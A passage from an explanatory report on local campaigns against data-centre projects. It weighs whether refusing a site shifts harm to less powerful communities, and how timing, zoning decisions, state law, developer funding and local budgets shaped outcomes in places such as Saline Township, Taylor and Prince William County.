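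Another argument for accepting a data centre is that refusing it shifts the harm to people with less power to object. The evidence for this is suggestive. Gutierrez found that the communities most exposed to pollution were almost absent from the record of successful opposition, and da Costa describes the neighbours who sued in Taylor as Black residents. If developers relocate, they have reason to choose places where they expect less resistance.

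Oberg responded by demanding rules for the whole county after the developer switched sites. Many organisers want state or national limits for the same reason. Accepting a data centre also probably doesn't spare anyone else, because space is so scarce that developers may well build in both places. The argument therefore supports common standards more than it supports any one town saying yes.

### Why similar campaigns ended differently

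Some opponents lost because they acted too late. In Taylor, neighbours sued after the land had been sold, and in East Whiteland, residents appealed years after the approvals. But in Saline, the project went ahead even though the board had refused it before granting any approvals.

The type of decision also matters, because boards have more freedom to refuse some requests than others. Stokes County's commissioners could have refused the rezoning but approved it. Van Buren's commissioners had much less freedom to refuse by the time they voted on the site plan.

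State law probably made the biggest difference in Saline and Hill County. Lucas said that Saline was in this position because it lacked industrial land, and that other communities might be better able to resist. A rural township could reduce the risk by setting aside some industrial land before a developer arrives, but it would then have to accept industry there. Lucas expected the data centre to help protect Saline from further claims of exclusionary zoning.

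Related Digital had a committed customer and could raise $16 billion, while the developers who lost in San Marcos and Pinal County had no confirmed tenant. But rich developers can lose too. Google withdrew in Indianapolis, and Amazon was defeated in Warrenton, Virginia. The local government's budget also matters. Monterey Park, California, a city of 60,000, answered a developer's legal threats and didn't back down, while Saline Township and Hill County gave in before a court had ruled.

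Residents themselves can sometimes beat well-funded developers in court. Twelve homeowners won the lawsuit that voided the Digital Gateway's rezoning in Virginia, according to *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (Andrews, 2026).
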